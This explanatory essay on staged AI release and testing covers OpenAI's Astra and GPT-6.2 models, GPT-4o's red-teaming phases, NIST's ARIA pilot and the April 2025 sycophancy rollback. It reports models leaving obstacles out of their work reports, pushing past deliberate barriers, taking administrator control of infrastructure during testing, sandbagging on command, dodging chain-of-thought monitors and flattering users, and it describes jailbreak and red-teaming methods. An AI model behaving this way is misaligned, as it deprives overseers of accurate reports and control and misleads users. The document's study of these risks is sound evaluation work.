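OpenAI published a good deal about Astra at launch, including unfavorable results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without detection. OpenAI released these documents as the first customers got access, so none of them could report what those customers found.

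On 29 September OpenAI (2026) updated the system card with an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The model was already on sale, but an agent that works unattended all day meets situations that rarely arise in chat. For testing purposes, dots were a new deployment, and four weeks of chat records would have been a poor guide to how they would behave.

### A model held back, and its successor

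On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to offer the public in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users about its work. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

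A model that persists through obstacles completes more tasks, but it will sometimes persist through one that someone put there deliberately. A single score combining persistence and obedience could have hidden that trade-off.

The evidence here came entirely from inside the company, before any customer could be harmed, and it changed a commercial plan. Most of the intervals in GPT-2's release produced no evidence that did as much. But only a short statement was published, and Jain's quoted remarks include no scores or indication of how far short the model fell, so outsiders can't judge whether the standard was high or the model unusually bad.

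OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, along with a lighter model called GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI shelved only the largest 6.1 model. Infobae mentions a GPT-6.1 Sol already on sale, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a safety document for a GPT-6.1 Terra.

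GPT-6.2 Astra is better at hacking than its predecessor. On the recent V8 and Chrome flaws, it got its own code to run in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5%. Irregular, an outside testing firm, found that the model could exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems but could not break into a fully protected target, and that it solved none of the firm's 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI tightened the default limits in response. It acknowledges that both new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, so most customers lost some functions with the upgrade. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by thezvi that quotes the system card at length, reports that at launch only a small, separately approved group, Daybreak Red, was due to get the version with fewer cyber refusals.

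OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also records problems of the kind that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, which was shelved partly because of how it reported its work, one of two reasons for the decision. Both new models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles when they report on their work, and the card has a page headed "Blocker Deception". GPT-6.2 may be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect and still slightly worse than GPT-6, but nobody outside OpenAI can check without GPT-6.1's scores. Publishing the results of a cancelled release would make the next release decision much easier to assess.

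Both models also resisted jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) less well in early tests, and OpenAI adjusted their refusals before release. This was an ordinary success for staged testing, although the tests had to be rerun on the corrected version for the result to be valid.

GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi suspects that it held back on biology questions, because OpenAI's tests found a slight decline while an outside firm, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Different questions or more cautious refusals could also explain the disagreement. If the suspicion is right, tests before release will increasingly understate what a model can do, and developers will discover its full capabilities only through real use.

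OpenAI has since made the stages a formal part of its process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes research in isolated environments, then practical use by employees, then public release, with a safety review before each step. Because employees use the model for real work, OpenAI can observe it in deployment before outsiders have access. The company relies most on isolation and monitoring in the first stage, when it is least sure how the model will behave, and more on the model's own conduct later. GPT-6.2 Astra had to pass an additional check because OpenAI rated it High for its ability to help improve AI systems. Before more staff could use it in Codex, the company assessed its behaviour and built a central system, Control Room, that can stop the model's tasks.

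### Unrepresentative early users

The argument for gradual release is that some facts about a model don't exist until people use it, and it is better to discover them with a thousand users than with a hundred million. Gradual release can also give defenders a hacking tool before attackers get it. In 2019 OpenAI expected staged release and sharing with partners to become a foundation of responsible publication because it thought the problems of large models would grow.

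One objection is that early users differ from later ones. For ordinary faults, reweighting often corrects for the difference. For example, Astra's first customers might mostly ask about security, and the safeguards might wrongly interrupt security requests more often than office work. OpenAI can then recalculate the interruption rate for the public's mix of requests, as long as the new users' requests are about as difficult as the first customers'.

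The calculation doesn't work for misuse, because a programme that vets its members should contain almost no criminals, and reweighting a sample without criminals can't show what criminals will do. Hired red teamers can partly substitute for them. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding against Astra, an attacker who tried ten would get at least one through about 59% of the time. The true figure could be lower because filters and account checks would still stand in the way, or higher because real attackers learn from each refusal.

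A developer could make a later stage more representative by drawing a random sample from ordinary applicants, rather than starting with its biggest customers or keenest fans. Random selection would let in a few bad actors, roughly in proportion to their share of applicants. This is useful for measurement, but acceptable only if the model can't do much damage in their hands. OpenAI was surely right to handpick testers for Astra's advanced cyber functions.

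### Harm before detection

The other objection is that a developer who learns from harm has already allowed it. The amount of harm depends on the number of users and how quickly the developer reacts. Suppose a model causes serious harm once in 100,000 tasks and each user sets it ten tasks a day. A thousand users would suffer one such harm every ten days on average, and ten million users would suffer a thousand a day. If the developer needs a week to notice and withdraw the model, the expected number of serious harms is 0.7 with a thousand users and 7,000 with ten million.

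Small stages therefore greatly limit the damage, but they may miss the problem. Over two weeks the thousand users would encounter 1.4 harms on average, with about a 25% chance of encountering none. If they encountered none, the company would go ahead with the full release and learn the true rate from ten million people. A longer stage makes this less likely, which is another reason to doubt that a developer can learn much from a one-day gap.

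Detection can be slower than in this example. Yeni Şafak reports that an experimental version of Astra gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and that staff didn't notice immediately. Customers are harder to monitor than a company's own systems. Automatic monitors can stop a task within moments, but only if they recognise what is happening. Both Astra models have become better at evading monitors that read their reasoning. OpenAI found this mainly by instructing the models to evade monitoring, so it doesn't know how often they would do so unprompted.

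The objection is weak for common, reversible faults, such as badly formatted spreadsheets or needless interruptions, because the developer can correct them and apologise. The objection is much stronger for the theft of a database, which a later filter can't undo, and strongest for published weights, because the developer can't withdraw the model after finding a problem. If a single failure would be intolerable, learning from users is the wrong method at any scale, and the developer has to rely on capability tests with the safeguards off. Before any customer used Astra, OpenAI had found through such tests that it was Critical.

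## Red teaming in phases: GPT-4o and the NIST ARIA pilot

Red teamers can imitate hostile users before a developer releases a model, but the version they attack may differ from the one customers later get. In 2024 OpenAI dealt with this by giving outside testers successively newer versions of GPT-4o, a model that takes in and produces speech as well as text. NIST instead tested the same applications in three ways in the pilot of its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI).

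### GPT-4o's four phases

More than 100 outside red teamers tested GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. They spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). OpenAI asked them to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and attack the safeguards as the company developed them, especially those for speech.

| Phase | Testers | Version | Safeguards | Interface | Conversations |
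|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints, with audio and text | None listed | Internal tool | One message and one reply |
| 2 | 30 | Later checkpoints, which also took images | Early ones | Internal tool | Single and multiple turns |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and release candidates, which also produced images | Improved ones, still under test | Internal tool | Multiple turns |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, with audio and video in and audio out | Not listed separately | Voice mode in the iPhone app | Multiple turns in real time |

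The phases had 170 places in total, so some people probably took part more than once. Returning testers can check whether OpenAI has fixed a fault they found earlier, but their attempts are a poor guide to what a newcomer would try.

Because so much changed between phases, the number of faults found in each one would be hard to interpret. If testers found fewer faults in phase 4, the safeguards might have improved, or the app might have given testers fewer ways to attack than the internal tool did. A larger group is also more likely to find any given fault. If each tester independently has a 3% chance of finding it, ten testers have a 26% chance between them, and 65 testers have an 86% chance. A fault first found in phase 3 could easily have been there since phase 1.

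OpenAI had already deployed GPT-4o with text output when METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models, assessed it. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the abilities it measured, which included software engineering and cybersecurity. If it had found one, OpenAI could still have changed its plans for speech, but people were already using the text version. Red teaming of the API, which other companies use to build the model into their products, was still under way when OpenAI published the system card in August.

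### Choosing the testers and the version

According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI starts a red-team campaign by listing its open questions about a model and the people who might misuse it, then recruits testers to match. For GPT-4, it gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, misinformation and bias mattered more. OpenAI's own staff usually choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early results, and the outside experts then narrow or widen the list.

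Choosing which version to test means trading early warning against realism. Testers who get a model before OpenAI adds safeguards can discover its basic abilities in time to influence training. But such a model is harder to use, may not show everything it will later be able to do, and may change so much that the findings become obsolete. A version with most of its safeguards can still lack the monitoring and account bans of the real product. Only the released system has all of these, but any fault testers find in it has already reached users.

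The interface also affects what testers find. API access lets them run attacks from a script, while the finished app shows them what customers will see. A specialised tool can display several answers to one prompt side by side, which makes an occasional bad answer easier to spot.

Human red teaming is slow and expensive, and it can distress people who read harmful material all day. Ahmad and colleagues also expect it to require more expertise as models improve, because fewer people will be able to judge whether an answer about a subject like chemistry is dangerous. These are good reasons to reuse what the testers find.

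### From conversations to automated tests

OpenAI's work on DALL-E 3 shows how it turned red-team findings into a repeatable test:

1. Testers found gaps in the safeguards against misleading images, sexual content and images of self-harm.
2. OpenAI took the testers' prompts for some of these areas as seeds and used GPT-4 to write more prompts like them.
3. It gave the larger set to the language model that turns users' requests into instructions for DALL-E 3.
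4. A classifier based on GPT-4 checked whether that language model had refused each forbidden request or rewritten it enough to be acceptable.

OpenAI could then repeat the test with little effort on every new version. The test covers only the instructions, however, so it would miss a harmful picture that came from a harmless instruction. The new prompts are also variations on the testers' ideas, so generating 10,000 of them doesn't add any kind of attack that the testers hadn't thought of.

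For GPT-4o, OpenAI built several tests from the red teamers' data and sometimes replayed that data in different voices. It also used Voice Engine, its speech generator, to convert existing written tests into speech. It then played the recordings to the model and usually graded a transcript of the reply.

Automated tests allow a direct comparison between an early version of GPT-4o and the deployed one. When asked to identify a speaker from the voice alone, the early version correctly refused 83% of the time and the deployed version 98%. Correct answers to permitted requests, such as naming the source of a famous quotation, rose from 70% to 83%. Appropriate responses to questions about a speaker's traits, such as intelligence or accent, rose from 60% to 84%. OpenAI had trained the model on these behaviours between the two versions. If the training examples closely resembled the test questions,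 the improvement would probably be smaller for requests from real users.

A fixed prompt also can't adapt to the assistant's replies as a human tester can. Suppose a red teamer gets the bank's assistant to reveal an account number in the sixth message, after adjusting each message to the previous reply. A test that keeps only the sixth message leaves out the persuasion that made it work. If the company replays all six, a newer assistant may answer the first one differently, and the other five will no longer fit the conversation. The company could have another AI model play the attacker and adapt to each reply, but then differences in scores between two versions of the assistant would partly reflect differences in the attacks.

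On safety tests that OpenAI converted from text to speech, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 93% of the time, compared with 95% in writing, which suggests that its refusals carry over well. But the artificial voices in these tests leave out background noise, people talking over each other and much of the variation in tone. During testing, OpenAI saw the safeguards weaken when the audio was poor, noisy or full of echoes, and when someone interrupted the model. OpenAI describes this evidence as anecdotal, so the size of the effect is unknown, but tests with clean recordings could not have revealed it.

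Some faults are obvious to a listener but don't appear in a transcript. On rare occasions, for example, GPT-4o replied in an imitation of the user's own voice. OpenAI responded by adding a classifier that checks the model's speech and stops it if the voice isn't an approved one. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4% of its alarms in English were false.

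For AI agents, which can use tools as well as answer questions, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording every tool call and use of memory during red teaming, because the final answer alone may look harmless. It advises developers to turn each successful discovery of an attack into an automated test that every new version must pass before release. It also warns that an agent can pass a red-team evaluation and then fail after a model upgrade. Rerunning old attacks will catch old faults that return, but finding new faults still takes people, or at least programs that invent new attacks.

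### Three tests of the same application

Five organisations submitted seven text chatbots to ARIA's pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025). Each chatbot had to handle one or more of three scenarios. It had to discuss a series without giving away the plot in TV Spoilers, respect a user's diet in Meal Planner, and give accurate travel advice in Pathfinder.

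These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones so that members of the public could attack the applications safely. A chatbot that reveals an ending has failed to protect restricted information, which in another product might be a medical record. However, developers train models specifically to refuse dangerous requests and rarely train them to withhold TV spoilers, so results on spoilers may be a poor guide to results on dangerous requests.

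NIST tested the applications at three levels:

- In model testing, usually a single engineer ran a fixed script. It had three prompts for TV Spoilers, eight for Meal Planner and five for Pathfinder.
- In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules, for example by getting a travel planner to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. An application could also break the rules by withholding information that it was allowed to give.
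- In field testing, people used the applications for an ordinary purpose of their own choice within each scenario, such as planning a meal they might like, and sent as many messages as they wanted.

The red teaming took place in September and October 2024 and was open to any adult living in the United States. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report that 457 people enrolled. They argue that a company's own red team may be too uniform and may look for the harms the company has already defined. The published scores are based on far fewer people. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) had questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

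Field testing of this kind comes before deployment. Schwartz and colleagues count its controlled setting as an advantage because evaluators can explore risks without exposing the public to them. They add that a model is less likely to have seen the questions in training, since it is hard to predict what thousands of people will ask. But the pilot's field testers only reported on a questionnaire how likely they would be to eat the meal or catch the train, which is a weaker test of the advice than having to do so.

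### How the pilot scored an application

Seven trained annotators read the conversations and answered questions about them, such as whether the application had broken a rule or given out-of-date information. The red teamers and field testers rated their own experience. NIST converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, on which higher means riskier, and combined them in steps:

1. It summarised the answers to each question across conversations.
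2. It combined the questions into one score from the annotators and another from the users, taking the median for field testers' ratings and the mean for the rest.
3. It averaged those two scores to get a result for each level of testing. Model testing had no users, so its result came from the annotators alone.
4. It took the highest of the three levels as the application's overall score.

Taking the highest score prevents two good results from hiding a bad one. But it also lets one unreliable result determine the total, and a level with few conversations is more likely to produce an extreme score by chance.

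The table gives the scores for the three applications whose results NIST published as examples. The last two rows are recalculated from the published answers, using only the five annotator questions that NIST asked at all three levels. Model testing used only these five questions, so recalculating does not change its score.

| | Travel planner (A) | TV guide (B) | Meal planner (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
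| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, shared questions only | 3.04 | 3.74 | 3.41 |
| Field testing, shared questions only | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each had a different model and a different task. It also had not yet estimated the uncertainty in the scores, so small differences between levels may not be meaningful.

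### Where the three levels disagreed

Each application's overall score came from a different level of testing: red teaming for the travel planner, field testing for the TV guide and model testing for the meal planner. Any single test would have missed the worst result for two of the applications, which seems a strong argument for running all three, although part of the disagreement between levels comes from the scoring.

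The TV guide's high field score depends heavily on how its users felt. They gave it the middle score of 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, but 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0 for revealing spoilers. If NIST had used the mean of those five ratings (3.33) instead of the median (5.00), the field score would have been about 3.46, slightly below the red-team score, and the overall score would have fallen from 4.29 to 3.55. The zero for spoilers may also be too low, because somebody who hasn't seen a series may not recognise a spoiler.

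On the shared questions, all three applications scored 0.6 to 0.9 points higher in red teaming than in field testing. This is expected, since red teamers were trying to cause failures and field testers weren't. The consistent gap is encouraging for predicting field results from red teaming, but three applications are far too few to establish a rule.

Model testing was much less consistent. It gave the lowest score for the travel planner and the TV guide, and by far the highest for the meal planner. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the meal planner may cope badly with single automated prompts, that its users may have missed faults the annotators noticed, or that the script may not resemble ordinary use. They also note that the high scores came from small samples.

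The script makes the last explanation plausible. Seven of its eight meal prompts are requests for how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with a different budget, allergy or number of guests, and the eighth is a question about whether there should be cheese. Some of the prompts start with phrases such as "Actually, this is what I meant", which would confuse a chatbot that received them separately. An application that handled this one request badly could get a very low score and still be good at planning other meals.

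Annotators also answered that they couldn't tell whether an application had broken a rule in 111 of 964 initial assessments. On some questions, the applications scored almost the same. Their field-test scores for low-value information were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42, and the whole group of questions that included this one had only 65 annotations in the pilot. Averaging such a question with the others pulls the applications' scores closer together without giving a developer much information about any of them.

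The pilot showed that evaluators can put the same application through three kinds of test and keep the results separate. Readers can recalculate the totals because NIST published the underlying answers. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* for people who want to run similar evaluations.

### Changing the model or changing the test

OpenAI and NIST both tested in several rounds, but for different purposes. OpenAI tested GPT-4o while the model was still changing, so that it could find and correct faults before release. NIST wanted to know whether scripted tests, hostile testers and ordinary users would lead to the same conclusion, so it kept the application fixed throughout.

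OpenAI's phases don't show on their own whether a result for an early version of the model still holds for the final one, because the testers, interface and safeguards changed along with the model. The automated tests can show this for the behaviour they cover, as long as the questions and grading stay the same.

The developer may instead want to know whether a laboratory result will hold when ordinary people use the same version. ARIA's design suits this question better, although comparing its levels fairly requires shared questions and enough conversations. The design can't show whether the answer will still apply after the next update.

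Combining the designs would reveal more than either does alone. Suppose an early version of the bank's assistant makes mistakes in 8% of scripted tasks and 12% of letters in a trial with clerks. The company revises it, and the error rate in scripted tasks falls to 4%. If the error rate in letters fell in proportion, it would now be 6%. But if the company had only tuned the assistant to the script, that rate could still be 12%, and further scripted tests would not reveal this.

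With 200 independent letters, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, small enough to tell 6% from 12% fairly reliably, but not 6% from 8%. The company would need to run the script on both versions and hold a second trial with clerks, so that each version is tried by a modest number of them. The clerks in the two trials should be similar but not the same people, because those from the first trial would have learned to work around the assistant's mistakes.

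### The tested version and the released one

Developers sometimes deliberately test a different version of a model from the one they release. To find out whether GPT-4o could help someone create a biological threat, OpenAI trained a research version that would answer dangerous questions without refusing. Customers would not get this version, but it gave a better measure of the model's knowledge than the released one would have.

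The mismatch is a problem when readers take a result for one version as evidence about another. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the experts had access to early versions and to precursors of the launch model with unfinished safeguards. OpenAI tested the launch version on 10 March 2023. The experts' findings could guide the safeguards, but the evidence that the finished safeguards worked came from OpenAI, which had built them.

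The fourth phase of GPT-4o's red teaming came closer to testing the real product, because 65 external testers used final candidates in the actual app. But a final candidate may not be the version a company releases, and OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o afterwards, including with an April 2025 update that went wrong.

The same difficulty remains in 2026. OpenAI adjusted its models' refusals after the early jailbreak tests reported in the GPT-6.2 system card, so those results no longer describe what customers can get the models to do. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra without its cyber filters. That model's original system card also didn't cover the always-on agents that OpenAI added later.

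Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose which version testers used and when. For each important finding, it would also help to know which safeguards were on and whether anyone had repeated the test on the released version. A developer should already have this information in its test records. Without it, readers can't tell whether OpenAI has fixed a fault reported in a system card or customers still face it.

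## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when test stages disagree

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The updated model praised bad ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Before the launch, OpenAI had tested the update on fixed sets of prompts, with expert testers, and with a small share of its users. Some of the experts had misgivings, but OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it liked it.

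### How the update passed review

OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning, using a set of reward signals to score the model's answers. Staff often test minor changes separately before combining them. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of these changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal.

OpenAI gave its early assessment of the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Tests of the separate changes couldn't have revealed this combined effect, so OpenAI depended on its checks of the finished model to catch it.

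One of those checks was an A/B test, in effect a small staged release. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users a new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one.

| Check | What OpenAI examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
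| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on trials | Experienced model designers' impressions from talking to the model | Some thought it felt slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, discouraged it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the company hadn't yet added that work to its launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

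The order of the last two checks is uncertain. OpenAI lists the hands-on trials before the A/B test, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries put them after it. In their account, engineers narrowed many candidates to a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, tested those on users, and picked the favourite, called HH internally. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then examined it. If the trials came first, OpenAI could have designed the A/B test to investigate the experts' concern, but if they came last, the experts had to argue against a version that users had already preferred in the A/B test.

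The accounts also differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on trials, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, apparently before the launch.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder (2025), Sam Altman announced on 29 April that free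 users had the earlier version back and that paying users would get it later that day.

### Why favourable ratings were misleading

The A/B test was the most realistic of the four checks because real people brought their own requests, which gave it roughly the right weights in the failure-rate formula. But it counted an answer as a failure only if the user disliked it or used ChatGPT less. A flattering answer that persuaded someone to make a bad decision would probably have counted as a success.

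Suppose the bank's clerks rate 10,000 answers from each version of their assistant. In 9,500 cases they ask routine questions, and they approve of 60% of the answers from either version. In the other 500 they ask whether a letter containing a mistake is ready to send. They approve of 40% of the old version's answers, which point out the mistake, and 80% of the new version's, which praise the letter. Overall approval rises from 59% to 61%, entirely because the new version praises letters that contain mistakes. The gain is nearly three standard errors, so it would look like a real improvement. Collecting more ratings would only make the bank more confident that the new version is better, when it is actually worse.

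Research on people's preferences suggests this is a realistic danger. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, of how 11 models responded to personal dilemmas. The models sided with the user 49% more often than humans did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced they were right.

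The A/B test also wasn't independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained the update on thumbs ratings and then used them to help judge it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, OpenAI also trained GPT-4o updates on millions of users' choices between two answers, another measure its A/B tests used. A good result therefore partly showed that the training had raised approval. OpenAI needed a measure it hadn't trained on, for the same reason testers need a withheld test set.

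*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports an experiment in which tests before and during use agreed but missed a fault. It compares a baseline version of a working chatbot with two versions trained to earn more "love" reactions from users. Each version received at least a million prompts. The moderately trained version earned 9.7% more "love" reactions than the baseline, and the heavily trained version earned 28% more, broadly as the offline scores had predicted. But the researchers also found that the chatbot had begun to end conversations unnecessarily, especially in the heavily trained version. Both tests measured users' approval, so their agreement was not evidence that the chatbot was behaving well.

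Ratings of single answers also miss effects that build up over weeks. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Four employees told the Times that HH users were also more likely to come back daily. That measures more than one answer, but people may return because a chatbot is useful or because they have come to depend on it. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more, but the finding makes frequent use a doubtful sign of benefit.

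Rare harm would have been hard to detect even with the right measure. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 7 people in a trial of 10,000. If a new version doubled that number to 14, the increase would be hard to distinguish from chance. In April, OpenAI also wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

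### OpenAI as a witness to its own mistake

OpenAI knows the most about the update, but it also has an interest in how the story is told. Its admission that it launched the update despite testers' misgivings is convincing because it is embarrassing and because the employees interviewed by the Times independently describe the same decision. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is less certain, because neither of its accounts includes the obvious check, which would have been retraining the model without the thumbs signal.

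OpenAI also left out the A/B scores, the number of users in the test and the number of experts who objected. Outsiders can't fill these gaps by testing the model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that the last fixed version of GPT-4o available from OpenAI dates from November 2024, five months before the update. Even so, the second account was unusually detailed. Willison (2025), who had called the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage.

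The case shows that real users can favour a version that its developer withdraws days later. A single case can't establish how often user trials mislead developers, or how reliable the expert testers are. We know about the testers' warning because it came true. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and ignoring the testers' unease in April would be easier to understand if they had felt uneasy about all five than if they had objected only to this one.

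### Which result can block a release

OpenAI described its choice in April as whether to withhold an update with good evaluations and user ratings because of "the subjective flags of the expert testers". That framing made the company likely to favor the evaluations and ratings. It had no agreed rule for how much weight to give the testers' concerns. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but its tests for fabricated facts and deception had mostly served to track progress.

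A developer could decide how much doubt to tolerate by comparing the harm from delaying a good update, D, with the harm from launching a bad one, H. It should delay when the probability that the update is bad is greater than D / (D + H). If a bad launch would do 19 times as much harm as a needless delay, that threshold is 5%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a vague warning from experienced testers could plausibly have justified a few days' delay.

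Those days would be best spent measuring the problem the testers had warned about. Testers who suspected flattery could write 200 prompts in which a user proposes a bad plan, give them to both versions, and have graders count the endorsements without knowing which version wrote each answer. If the old version endorsed 10% of the plans and the new one 25%, the difference would be about four standard errors. If the testers had merely disliked a change of style, the same test could have cleared the update.

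A rule written before the results come in might look like this:

| Result | Agreed response |
|---|---|
| A safety or behaviour score misses its minimum | Hold the release, however much users like it |
| Several expert testers report the same concern | Pause and measure the behaviour they describe |
| The new measurement confirms the concern | Correct the model and repeat the affected tests |
| The new measurement finds no problem | Release, and monitor that behaviour in use |
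| Users prefer the new version | Count this in its favour only if it has met every minimum |

In a single combined score, a model's popularity could make up for a serious fault. Setting a separate minimum for each test prevents this, but adding tests that can block a release produces more false alarms. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good model, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail it. Requiring the model to fail the same test again on fresh questions cuts that to about 5%, but also lets more real faults through. For severe harms, the developer may prefer to accept the false alarms.

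Minimums need a fixed standard as well as a comparison with the previous version. The March version that OpenAI restored in April was itself sycophantic. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding. If each update is allowed to be slightly more flattering than the one before, all of them can pass while the behaviour gets steadily worse.

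### OpenAI's changes and their results

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including fabrication, deception, reliability and personality, as grounds to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and improve its offline and A/B tests. In some cases, it would also let interested users try a model and comment on it before launch in an optional "alpha" phase. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

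OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score on fixed prompts of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, a fall of 64%. In early A/B tests, OpenAI graded a random sample of real answers for sycophancy instead of relying on users' approval. Sycophantic answers were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The two methods gave similar results, but OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a training reward. If it graded the tests in the same way, the model may have improved less by other measures.

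Outside studies have found improvements in OpenAI's newer models. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. Better training could explain these results without any change in how OpenAI decides on launches.

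Users' preferences continued to conflict with other evidence. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. It finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. According to the Times, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in October 2025 that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

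OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because of how the model reported its work to users, which is the best evidence that behaviour can now stop a launch. That decision followed several serious security incidents, so the 2025 promise may not have been the main reason. There is less evidence for the alpha phase. OpenAI used alpha testers for GPT-6 Astra, but it handpicked those who tried the advanced cyber functions, whereas the 2025 plan was for interested users to volunteer.

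OpenAI has published safety documents for smaller ChatGPT updates, including *GPT-5.6* (2026) for one in August. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update on 7 October, has sections on mental health, fabrication and cases that users had flagged.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. The model's score on OpenAI's mental health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new score. If the old score was about as precise, the fall is a little over two standard errors of the difference and probably not due to chance.

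OpenAI disclosed these declines, as it had promised to do, and released the update anyway. It evidently doesn't block every update that makes more factual errors, even though it treats such errors as grounds to block a launch. The company may have judged the new error rates acceptable because they were still below August's. But its release note included no comparison of how much the two versions flattered users, so outsiders can't judge whether the reduction in flattery was worth the loss of accuracy.

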